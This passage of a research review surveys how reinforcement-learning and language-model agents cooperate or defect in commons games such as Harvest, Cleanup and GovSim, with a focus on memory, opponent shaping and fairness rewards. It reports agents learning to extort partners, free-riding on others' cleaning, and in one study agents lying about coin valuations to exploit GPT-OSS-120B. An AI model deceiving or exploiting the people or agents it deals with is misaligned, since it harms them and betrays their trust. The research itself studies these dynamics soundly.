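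To see why, Weis and colleagues studied the process in stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against the fixed players, and it learned to find a good response to each of them within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, because an agent that adapts to whatever brings it more reward can be led into unequal cooperation. Finally, they trained two of these extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and weight updates then reinforced the change.

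The steps were less reliable with A2C. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25 per round from its frozen victim, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI extorter, but its behaviour was more irregular. Pairs of A2C extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

In two ablations, the agents ended in mutual defection. In the first, the researchers removed the fixed players. In the second, they kept the fixed players but described each agent's partner to it at the start of the game, giving either a fixed player's exact probabilities or a signal that the partner was another learner. An agent with this information didn't need to learn about its partner during the game, so its partner had no learning to shape. Identification did help human groups in the Cleanup experiment, where it showed how much each person had cleaned rather than what kind of player they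 were.

### Advantage Alignment in Commons Harvest

None of these experiments had more than two players in a game. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, tested a different form of opponent shaping on Commons Harvest Open, where seven agents, each with a limited view, harvest apples from six patches.

Their method doesn't follow the others' learning over many episodes. It assumes that other agents choose actions more often the more reward they expect from them. An agent can then influence the others by making their reward depend on how things have gone for it. The method does this through the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out for an agent than the agent's average prospects in that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if agent i's own advantage Aᵢ is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces it with

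Aᵢ*(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ [ Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} Aᵢ(k) ] Σ_{j≠i} Aⱼ(t).

The sum in square brackets adds the agent's own past advantages, discounting older ones by γ. The last sum adds the other agents' current advantages, and β weights the whole extra term.

For example, an agent that eats the last apple in a patch might have an advantage of 1 while the others have a combined advantage of −2. With β set to 1 and the single γ in front ignored, if the agent's past advantages add up to 1, the modified advantage is 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1, and training makes the action less likely. If they add up to −1, the modified advantage is 1 + (−1) × (−2) = 3, and training makes the action more likely. The agent learns to spare the others when things have gone well for it and to harm them when things have gone badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this produced a policy close to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and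 then copies the partner's last move.

Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term disappears at a Nash equilibrium, because every action the agents take there has zero advantage. The method can therefore steer agents while they are still learning, but it does not move them out of an equilibrium they have fully settled into, which can include stripping every patch.

In the Commons Harvest test, five copies of the trained agent shared the map with two exploiters. The score is the average return of the five copies, scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and a greedy baseline agent with an LSTM scores 1. Advantage Alignment scored 1.78 in one scenario and 1.48 in the other, for an average of 1.63. No other method, including training agents on the sum of all rewards, averaged more than 0.94.

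These figures come from the best of ten training runs, which the researchers evaluated 100 times. The repeated evaluation measures precisely how well that one agent performed, but not how often the method produces such an agent. The score also leaves out what the two exploiters earned, so it doesn't measure the state of the whole commons.

The best agent guarded a patch, zapped any agent that approached and ate with moderate restraint inside, a behaviour also seen in the first version of Harvest. The researchers found this behaviour with β at 1. At 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate as fast as they could. At 2, most produced agents that moved from patch to patch and left some apples on each. These agents had the highest total return when everyone followed the same policy, but greedy agents could exploit them, and they did poorly in the test. The score of 1.63 is therefore evidence more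 for defending territory than for shared restraint.

The agents did have a memory: they used a gated transformer, a network that looks back over a window of recent observations, rather than an LSTM or GRU. The paper gives the window as 30 steps in the main text and 15 in the appendix. Both are shorter than the 40 steps an empty spot takes on average to regrow its apple, even in a well-stocked patch. The running sum of past advantages covers a longer period, but it is part of the training algorithm, and the agent can't use it during play.

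The training algorithm also requires the other agents' advantages, and therefore their rewards, which an independent learner doesn't have. This information was easy to get because five of the seven agents in each training game were copies of the current policy. The other two were earlier versions of it, which kept the partners varied. During play, each agent acted only on what it saw.

### The same rule in language models

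Language models bring to these games both a written record of play and habits of cooperation from their training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this is enough. They used three two-player games:

- a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral labels for the two actions;
- Split No-Comm, in which players bid for items that they value differently, and get shares in proportion to their bids if they ask for too much;
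- Trust-and-Split, in which players bid for coins after exchanging messages about how much each of them values the coins.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on each agent's own reward led models from several families to greedy play in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models started out more cooperative and became greedy during training.

The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with Advantage Alignment. As in Commons Harvest, the model sometimes played against earlier versions of itself. Removing one component at a time gave these average rewards per round over three runs:

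| Training | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the alignment term, every run ended in greedy play, even though the model still played with earlier versions of itself and could still see the earlier rounds. Removing the varied partners mattered mainly in Split No-Comm, where it made the agents greedy.

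The trained agents were also hard to exploit. Piche and colleagues froze them and trained new agents to earn as much as possible against them in Trust-and-Split, and the new agents learned to cooperate. New agents trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, learned to exploit it instead, sometimes by lying about which player valued the coins more.

Training was unreliable, however. Two of eight runs with the full method ended in greedy play. When the researchers applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text.

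A related method uses a shaper that adapts to a partner's learning, as COALA-PG does. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that 90% of ordinary training runs in a repeated Stag Hunt settled on the worse equilibrium, where both players hunt hare, and that a shaper could fix this.

### What the memory contributed

Most of the comparisons in these studies kept the agents' memory the same and varied other parts of the setup. Agents with the same network and history stopped cooperating when the researchers changed the credit rule, removed the naive or fixed partners, or set the weight of the alignment term to zero. A long memory is therefore not enough to produce cooperation.

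Few experiments test whether a long history is necessary, which would mean shortening the memory and keeping everything else the same. The closest evidence is the exact analysis by Meulemans and colleagues, where the learning-aware agents remembered only the previous round. They still learned to extort naive learners and to cooperate with each other. The training calculation followed the partner through many updates, so the agents didn't have to track those updates themselves. In a simple game, it seems that agents can play without a long history if the training calculation includes one.

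In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of memory. In their matrix games, the policy that chooses actions receives only the outcome of the previous round. A second network, with a GRU, processes the record of each match and determines how the policy changes before the next one. It carries its memory from match to match and uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. Across four matrix games and the Coin Game, a small two-player game on a grid, this method had the highest average score in tournaments against other shaping methods, some of which had access to their opponents' policies.

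A policy with so little memory would probably do worse in Harvest or Cleanup. In a matrix game, the previous round shows exactly what the partner did, but restraint in Harvest is hard to recognize from a single step. A longer history could also show the agent what kind of partner it faces and how that partner has been changing, as it did for the agents of Weis and colleagues. But neither the CleanUp-lite study nor the Commons Harvest study trained its shaping agents without memory, so their results can't show how much a longer history helps.

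Of these results, only the Commons Harvest score comes from a full-size version of Harvest or Cleanup. It also depends least on a long history, because the agents could look back at most 30 steps. The results for full learning histories come from two-player games, where withholding cooperation affects only one partner. In a larger group, it would affect all the other agents, who would also be learning from one another.

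Advantage Alignment itself can run with more agents. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied it to a simulation of climate investment that by default has five companies and three investors. It led to greater total wealth than the other methods they tried, but they first had to make spending on climate protection 70 times as effective, because the simulation was hardly a social dilemma with its original settings.

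Length is a further obstacle for methods that rely on the history itself. The twelve agents in the first version of Harvest took about 900 episodes to learn to strip the map. At 1,000 steps per episode, a history showing all of this learning would be about 900,000 steps long, roughly 140 times the longest sequence in CleanUp-lite.

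## Written notes carried from round to round

A history that shows other agents learning can be hundreds of thousands of steps long. A language model can instead condense a whole game into a few lines of written notes and read them before the next game.

In *OpenSocialJax*, the fullest test on the apple games, Guo and colleagues had eight language models play altered versions of Harvest and Cleanup. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, and five open models. Every team ate all the apples in its orchard in every trial, and in nearly every team fewer agents helped clean the river as the trials went on.

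### Hidden rules and a notebook

In most experiments, five copies of one model played five trials as a team on the same map. Each agent saw an 11-by-11 window of the map and was told that only the apples it ate would count toward its score.

In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five hues and three shades. An agent has to turn dark waste into mid, then into light, before clearing it. To make a tool, the agent picks up two base tools in a particular order. Only seven of the 16 possible pairs work, and these change from episode to episode, with about 58 million possible assignments.

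In OpenHarvest, apples have five colours and ripen in three stages. An apple's colour and the stage at which an agent eats it determine the agent's reward and how fast the spot regrows. Regrowth otherwise follows the usual rule, except that an apple that rots uneaten grows back by itself. The prompt includes these rules and a warning that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial, so agents didn't have to ruin an orchard to learn of the danger.

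Between trials, each agent kept its own lessons, along with the rules and trial summaries that the software recorded. The summaries included what the agent had seen the others do. Each agent was identified by a letter, so the others could recognize it in later trials.

This memory made agents much quicker. In the first OpenCleanup trial, most models spent between a fifth and a third of their steps exploring, mainly to find working tools. In later trials, most spent less than 5%. The Claude team ate its first apple at step 157 on average in the first trial and at step 47 in later ones. The average fell from 145 to 74 for GPT-6-Sol and from 390 to 257 for Qwen3.5-4B, the slowest model.

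### The orchard

Seven of the eight models stripped the orchard early in every trial and did no better with experience. Most earned little more than a scripted player that ate apples as fast as it could. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive much longer, though never to the end. An empty orchard at the end of a trial does not by itself prove overharvesting, because the agents knew that a trial lasted 400 steps and even a careful team should pick its last apples just before then.

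The table shows how the teams did in OpenHarvest. The last column is approximate because it is the return divided by the points per apple.

| Model | Payoffs known by trial 5 | Apples eaten at the best-paying stage | Points per apple | Return per agent | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 | 16 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 | 13 |
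| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 | 14 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 | 14 |

Knowing the rules made little difference by itself. DeepSeek's agents knew as many payoffs as Claude's but picked most of their apples too early. Claude's agents earned about 50% more than GPT-6-Luna's but ate only about 20% more apples, so picking apples at the right stage contributed more to their lead than keeping the orchard alive longer.

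The Claude agents' lessons changed over the trials. After the first trial, one of them recorded that it and another agent had eaten a patch bare by step 64, and wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." The orchard lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents wrote that holding back was not worthwhile because the others stripped the patches anyway. One lesson began, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays." The orchard then lasted for less time.

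A simple calculation shows how an accurate memory could have this effect. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple now. If it leaves the apple and the others do too, regrowth will bring it a reward of 3 over the rest of the trial, but if another agent takes the apple, it gets nothing. Leaving the apple is the better choice if the chance that the others will spare it is above one third. An agent with no record might guess that this chance is one half, which makes the expected reward for leaving the apple 1.5. If it then remembers others taking eight of ten apples it had spared, the expected reward for leaving the next one is only about 0.6, and the agent does better to eat it.

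The rivals described in these notes were copies of the same model. When one agent gave up restraint, it gave the others more evidence that restraint was futile. It also could no longer find out whether the others would leave apples alone if it spared them.

In OpenHarvest, the records may have made other agents look greedier than they were, even if every entry was accurate. The software logged the apples an agent saw others eat, but not the apples they walked past. In OpenCleanup, by contrast, the log included each shot an agent saw another fire at the waste, so cooperation was as easy to record as its absence.

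### The river

Guo and colleagues measured how widely a team shared the cleaning using the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σ sᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of all the waste cleared. This number is 5 if all five agents clean equally, 1 if one agent does everything, and 2.5 if one agent does 60% of the work and the other four do 10% each.

This number fell over the trials for nearly every model, although Claude's teams kept the most agents involved. A fall can mean either free-riding or a sensible division of labour, so the researchers compared it with total cleaning. Claude and Gemma kept cleaning a lot, and their returns held steady or rose, which suggests specialization. Both GPT-6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding. Qwen3.5-4B was the exception, probably because it was still learning how to make the tools.

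One GPT-6-Luna team shows how notes could encourage free-riding. In the second trial, agent A ate 39 apples without going to the river. It wrote in its notes that this had worked well and that it could rely on the others to clean. In the same trial, agent C cleared 49 cells, spent 114 steps in or beside the river and ate nothing.

Agent A's lesson was accurate about the trial it had just played, but it was a poor forecast if the other agents were drawing the same lesson, and agent C had good reason to. The agents never saw one another's scores, so A's record could not show how much cleaning had lowered C's score.

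### One cooperator among four others

Guo and colleagues also formed mixed teams with one agent each from Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash. The Claude agent behaved very differently in the two games.

In OpenCleanup, Claude's agent did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek's and Qwen's agents almost stopped. It noticed the free-riding, writing in one of its lessons that agent D never cleaned, and then assigned itself the job of clearing light green waste. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. But the models that cleaned least gained the most, while Claude's agent earned far less than it had among copies of itself.

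In OpenHarvest, Claude's agent still picked apples at their most valuable stage but no longer left any to regrow, and its return fell to the level of the other models. The mixed team emptied the orchard as fast as the teams made up only of those other models. "Apples held back mostly go to others," the agent wrote after one trial. It also noted that zapping the worst offender once or twice as punishment had not stopped that agent.

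In both games, the agent had a record of uncooperative partners, but cooperating with such partners benefited the agent only in OpenCleanup. The researchers' Schelling diagrams show this difference. They made the diagrams by telling GPT-6-Luna agents to care either about the group or only about themselves. In OpenHarvest, selfish agents earned more than cooperators no matter how many of the others cooperated. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in a group where everyone was selfish, because no apples grow unless somebody cleans. An accurate memory of free-riders therefore helps an agent find its best response, which was to eat fast in OpenHarvest but is not always to defect.

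### Did the notes cause the decline?

The study can't show how much the notes contributed, because all the language-model agents had them. Guo and colleagues tested single-model teams, mixed teams and the scripted greedy player, and made Schelling diagrams, but they didn't test agents without notes or trial summaries.

The first trial is the closest thing to a control, because agents began it without any lessons. Claude's orchard lasted longer in the second trial than in the first, so what the agents carried over seems to have helped initially. But they carried over knowledge of the map and the payoffs as well as lessons. In the first version of Harvest, agents ruined the resource once they became good at finding apples, and something similar could have shortened the orchard's life in the later trials here.

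An agent's written reasons are also uncertain evidence of why it acted. After one trial, a GLM-5.3-Flash agent planned to make a tool quickly and clear a belt of dark waste in the next, but it cleared none. The mixed teams provide firmer evidence that the Claude agent was responding to its partners, because only the partners had changed, not the model or the memory. But the agent could also see its rivals stripping patches during the current trial, so it might have reacted the same way without notes.

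The agents knew there would be five trials. The orchard reset after each one, so restraint in one trial could help an agent in the next only by leading the others to treat it better, and this benefit shrank as the last trial approached. That might partly explain the decline from the third trial on. In the lessons that the researchers quote, the agents blame rivals, not the approaching end, but only a test in which agents don't know the number of trials could rule this explanation out.

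The sample was also small. Each model played three episodes of each game, and every episode had its own map and rules, so the rise and fall of Claude's orchard comes from only three teams. The models also used different reasoning settings, from none for DeepSeek to medium for Claude, so their ranking is less certain than the failure they shared.

A direct test would be to keep the record of rules and delete only what the agents had written or seen about one another. If the orchard then lasted longer in later trials, memory of the others' behaviour probably caused the decline.

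### Changing only the length of the record

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in simpler games with no resource to deplete. Two or three copies of a model played for 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see, from none to 80. They told the agents that another round was very likely to follow, so the agents didn't know when the game would end. The record listed every player's past decisions word for word, and the agents reasoned in writing before each choice.

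One of the four games was a public goods game with three players. These are the percentages of cooperative choices:

| Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8 | 74 | 75 | 53 |
| Mistral-7B | 66 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4 | 83 | 63 | 46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 44 | 20 | 5 |
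| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 75 | 23 | 4 |

Some memory clearly helped. Without any, six of the seven models rarely cooperated, as one would expect of agents that cannot respond to what others do. But five models cooperated less with 80 rounds of history than with two, and the two GPT-OSS models' cooperation fell almost to its level without memory. Across all four games, a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 model-game combinations.

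Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection leads to retaliation, which stays in the record as a reason for further retaliation. An agent that sees only two rounds has to forgive, because the defection soon drops out of its history. When the researchers paired agents with short and long histories in a trust game, the long-memory agents cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout.

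To test whether the record's length or its content was responsible, the researchers kept it at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. All five models tested then cooperated substantially more than they had with the true record. The more real rounds the researchers put back, the smaller this recovery was.

This is the best evidence for the suspected mechanism in OpenSocialJax, though the set-ups differ in important ways. Notes are a summary, so a model can leave out old grievances. It can also turn a few bad experiences into a general rule, such as "restraint is futile", which stays in the notes until the model edits it. In these games, cooperation can resume in any round, whereas in Harvest a bare patch stays bare until the next trial.

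A long record doesn't always reduce cooperation, either. Two models in the table cooperated at every history length above zero. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning, its cooperation with 80 rounds of history rose from 50% to almost 100%.

### Earlier language-model agents in Commons Harvest

Language models had already overharvested in Melting Pot's version of the game. In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) put three agents on a map with six apple trees. GPT-4 chose the actions, and GPT-3.5 handled most of the other tasks, such as planning.

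These agents had an elaborate memory, but only within a single game. The software stored their observations and thoughts in a database. About every three turns, the model wrote three questions about recent events, retrieved relevant memories and added three "insights" to the database. The software selected memories based on how closely they matched the question and how recent they were.

The memory did not make the agents restrain their harvesting. The researchers told some groups to be cooperative and others to be selfish, but this hardly changed how often an agent approached the last apple on a tree. Cooperative groups earned the least, mainly because they were reluctant to fire the beam at agents that overharvested. When all three agents shared a single tree, no group sustained it.

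The agents did use information about an individual. In one scenario, the researchers told everyone at the start that an agent called Pedro was entirely selfish, and the other two then aimed 86% of their attacks at Pedro. But they hadn't worked out from their own memories that Pedro was selfish. Mosquera and colleagues conclude that agents need a way to learn such things themselves, by observation or from one another.

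*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) also found overharvesting with a small model. The untrained model emptied all six patches by about step 200. After further training, about 2.5 of the six were still alive at step 400.

### The shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of language models on a commons. The game has no map. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

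Five agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely. If they take 12 each, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. After the second month's catch, 20 remain and grow to 40, so in the third month there are not enough fish for everyone to take 12 tons.

The agents' memory followed a design called generative agents, which stores experiences as text and retrieves those relevant to the current decision. Out of 15 runs per model, the resource lasted all 12 months in eight runs with GPT-4o, seven with Claude 3 Opus, six with GPT-4-turbo, three with Qwen-110B and one with GPT-4. It never lasted that long with the other eight models in the main comparison. With most of these, the agents usually exhausted the resource in the first month, before they had any memories to draw on.

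The failures looked more like mismanagement, as in Moxnes's fisheries, than a deliberate decision to defect. When Piatti and colleagues asked models how much to harvest without group discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that were better at such questions also kept the resource going longer.

The researchers added a sentence to the agents' memory that gave the sustainable limit and warned that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. Groups then lasted much longer, by four months on average. Because the sentence gave the agents part of the reasoning, the result shows that a correct lesson helps but doesn't show whether agents can write one themselves.

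Conversation also limited overuse, which was 22% higher among the four best-performing models when agents could not talk. It also gave groups some ability to deal with a greedy member. In one test, four GPT-4o agents established their habits for three months before a newcomer joined. The newcomer's only goal was its own profit, and it had no information about the earlier months. The resource survived in 33% of runs, compared with 53% without the newcomer. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first but cut back after the others discussed it.

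Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, confirmed that large models could sustain the lake and that small ones failed without the added sentence. They also mixed DeepSeek-V3, one of the best performers, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and found that strong models could lead weaker ones to behave as they did. In OpenSocialJax, Claude's agent had no comparable influence over the orchard. It could not talk to its partners or make proposals to them, so it could encourage restraint only by leaving apples unpicked, and its partners then ate them.

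### Newer models and more reasoning

Later models manage the fishery better, but it still often collapses. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a modified version. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. The agents can talk to each other, and they record a memory after every round.

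When fish were plentiful, at least one agent reached the end of round 12 in 72.5% of 40 runs, and no agent starved in 52.5%. When the lake's capacity shrank over time, at least one agent reached the end in only 20% of runs. These rates aren't directly comparable with GovSim's because these agents could starve. In a second condition, agents could also write laws and vote on them. With plentiful fish, the share of runs without starvation rose to 75%, but the increase was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of tests.

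In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models that reason at length before acting managed a shared fund worse than other models in a public goods game. Seven agents each received 20 tokens per round and chose between two groups, one of which allowed members to reward and punish each other. Contributions to a group's fund grew by 60%, and its members shared the result equally, so in a group of seven, a contributor got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it put in.

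Every agent could see the previous five rounds, but the software relabelled the others each time, so nobody could track an individual free-rider. The table gives results over 15 rounds:

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
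| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

All five reasoning settings contributed less than the four conventional models. One o1-mini agent wrote that others had been contributing about 10 tokens, so it would earn the most by giving nothing. GPT-6-Luna's agent A later made a similar choice when it left cleaning the river to others.

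It is less clear that reasoning itself was the cause. The reasoning models differed from the others in more than how long they reasoned, and o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning settings. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its highest setting also come from a single run each. Liu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by having the same models play with and without written reasoning. When the history was long, the models generally cooperated more without it. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round without written reasoning and in only 7% of rounds with it. The researchers observe that agents often used the extra text to list past defections.

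Reasoning can help when the hard part is working out how much use the resource can sustain. But *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which tested eleven models including GPT-5 and o3 on a shared pool, found that this skill was not enough to preserve the pool. GPT-4o and o3 reasoned accurately about the pool and sustained it for a long time, while o4-mini and others answered several kinds of question almost perfectly but still lost the pool sooner.

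Extended reasoning did improve survival in Rehm's harshest setting, where the lake could eventually yield only 28 units per round, enough for four agents but not five. Agents that could make laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 2.5% of runs, and in 27.5% when they also reasoned at length. In all eleven successful runs with extended reasoning, the group had removed members.

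## What has sustained the resource besides memory

A group doesn't need a good memory to reduce the number of agents harvesting. Rehm's groups removed members, and agents in the first version of Harvest knocked rivals out with a beam. Researchers have also changed what agents are rewarded for, given them a common timetable, put one program in charge of the whole group, or let agents sign contracts. Many of these remedies work without memory, but they require things an independent learner doesn't have, such as knowledge of the others' rewards or a way to enforce a promise.

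### A dislike of unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues based inequity aversion on a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In that model, people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, earning more. The model applies to games that pay everyone at once. In Harvest, two equally successful agents rarely eat on the same step, so comparing their rewards step by step would show inequality where there is none. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared fading totals:

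eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t).

Here rⱼ(t) is player j's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a setting that determines how fast old rewards fade. Agent i then learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents. The weight α sets how much the agent dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. The strongest results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

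A weight of 0.05 is small, but the penalty recurs on every step until the total fades. Suppose that totals lose 5% per step, so that one apple adds 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 to the comparison between agents, summed over all steps. An agent that is already ahead of all the others and eats one more apple then loses 20 × 0.05 = 1 over time, which cancels the reward for eating it. The penalty for being behind is much larger. If one of four other agents is ahead and eats another apple, an agent that dislikes being behind loses 20 × 5/4 = 25. It can close the gap by fining the agent that is ahead.

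Each dislike worked well in only one of the two games. In Cleanup, in groups of five agents that disliked being ahead, two came to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the collective return was high. A dislike of being behind did not help. In Harvest, the dislike of being ahead helped only slightly, while the dislike of being behind made the harvest much more sustainable, even when only one agent in five had it.

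Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what each game requires. In Cleanup, an agent that dislikes being ahead can quickly narrow the income gap by cleaning, because this creates apples for others to eat. Fines discourage an agent from what it was doing but don't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents have to refrain from eating, and whether this narrows the gap depends on where the apples are, so the dislike of being ahead gives a noisy signal. But other agents can fine an overharvester while it is overharvesting.

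Fining took away a large part of what the Harvest groups had gained in apples. The Cleanup groups avoided this loss, but most of their members had to dislike earning more than others.

A simplified calculation in the paper's appendix suggests why numbers matter. Suppose that over the next few steps a defector earns d and a cooperator earns the smaller amount c, and that a share p of a large group cooperates. The average income is pc + (1 − p)d, so a defector is ahead of it by p(d − c). If the defector loses g points for each point of this lead, it ends up with

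d − gp(d − c),

which is less than c only if gp is greater than 1. With g at 2, cooperating pays over the short term only when more than half of the group already cooperates. Hughes and colleagues also found that a few agents with this dislike were easy to exploit.

### Making a distant loss immediate

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra reward, a dislike of being behind no longer helped in Harvest, and a dislike of being ahead no longer helped in Cleanup.

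Delaying a penalty by a few steps hardly changes its total over a long episode, so a delay should have done little harm if the extra reward worked only by making defection less profitable overall. The result suggests that the timing of the extra reward was essential. Incomes become unequal as soon as an agent eats, so inequity aversion replaces a distant loss with an immediate one.

A late signal can mislead an agent as well as fail to help it. If the penalty arrives after the agent has stopped overharvesting, the agent might learn to avoid whatever it is doing by then. The test therefore shows that a badly timed signal fails, but not whether it fails because the agent no longer gets useful information or because the late penalty teaches it the wrong thing.

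The fading total is itself a short memory. At the fading rate assumed above, almost nothing of a reward remains after 100 steps, so the total would hold little information about a patch that died earlier in the episode. It also cannot show whether an agent found a rich patch or stripped a poor one.

### Caring about future rewards

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, replaced this backward-looking comparison with a forward-looking one. At each step, their training algorithm takes the reward that each agent goes on to collect in the rest of the episode and combines these returns into one value. For two agents, it is

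u = (a × R_own^ρ + (1 − a) × R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The setting a is the weight on the agent's own return, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. At ρ = 1, the value is a plain weighted average. The Cleanup agents had a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these settings, a return of 100 for each agent is worth 100, while a return of 160 for the agent and 40 for the other is worth only about 63, though the total is the same.

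The main experiments used two agents. To make Cleanup harder, the researchers gave the cleaning beam a 50% chance of failing. The table compares four ways of rewarding the agents:

| Agents learned from | Cleanup, group reward per step | Cleanup runs in which both agents cleaned | Harvest, group reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
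| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |

All these agents had an LSTM, so the differences come from the reward, not from memory. In Harvest, agents with the combined preference collected apples at a steady rate until the end of the episode, while the other groups had harvested nearly all of them by then. Inequity aversion even did worse than self-interest, which suggests that its success depends on the settings and group size.

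The Harvest result is less certain than the Cleanup one because the researchers used a single random seed for it. They also varied the preference for equality in Harvest groups of five, but most values made no significant difference. An extreme value (ρ = −10) helped, though the harvest still declined during training. A weaker preference for one's own reward did prevent this decline in pairs, so altruism seems to have mattered more than fairness in Harvest.

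### Training for a fair total

In the study by Guo and colleagues, agents without memory sustained the resource on the open Harvest map when each was trained on the group's total reward. But that total can be high even if most of the group gets nothing.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) compared the total of the agents' expected returns with proportional fairness, which adds up the logarithms of those returns. Under proportional fairness, doubling a return from 10 to 20 counts as much as doubling one from 100 to 200, so an extra apple counts for more when it goes to an agent with a low return. Seven feed-forward agents with a window of 11 by 11 cells played Cleanup. They ate about 120 apples per episode under proportional fairness and about 40 under the total. With the total, only two of the seven learned to harvest, while the others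 cleaned or did nothing.

These agents trained for only 300,000 steps, in episodes of 100 steps, so they may have needed more training to learn from the plain total. Guo and colleagues' agents did well with that total in the same implementation of the game. When Xu and colleagues varied the weight each agent gave the others, groups using a weight of 0.7 ate the most apples, and those using full weight did worst.

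The same researchers then generalized the objective. In Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a setting α (unrelated to the α of inequity aversion) determines how much the poor count. Training credits an action with its effect on every agent, and divides the effect on agent j by that agent's expected return raised to the power α:

credit = Σⱼ Aⱼ / (ν + Vⱼ)^α.

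Aⱼ is the advantage for agent j, Vⱼ is its expected return, and ν is a small constant that keeps the divisor positive. If one agent's expected return is 100 and another's is 25, a gain for the poorer agent counts twice as much as the same gain for the richer one at α = 0.5, four times as much at α = 1 and eight times as much at α = 1.5. At α = 0, both gains count equally. The agents also update one after another, so each can account for the changes others have just made.

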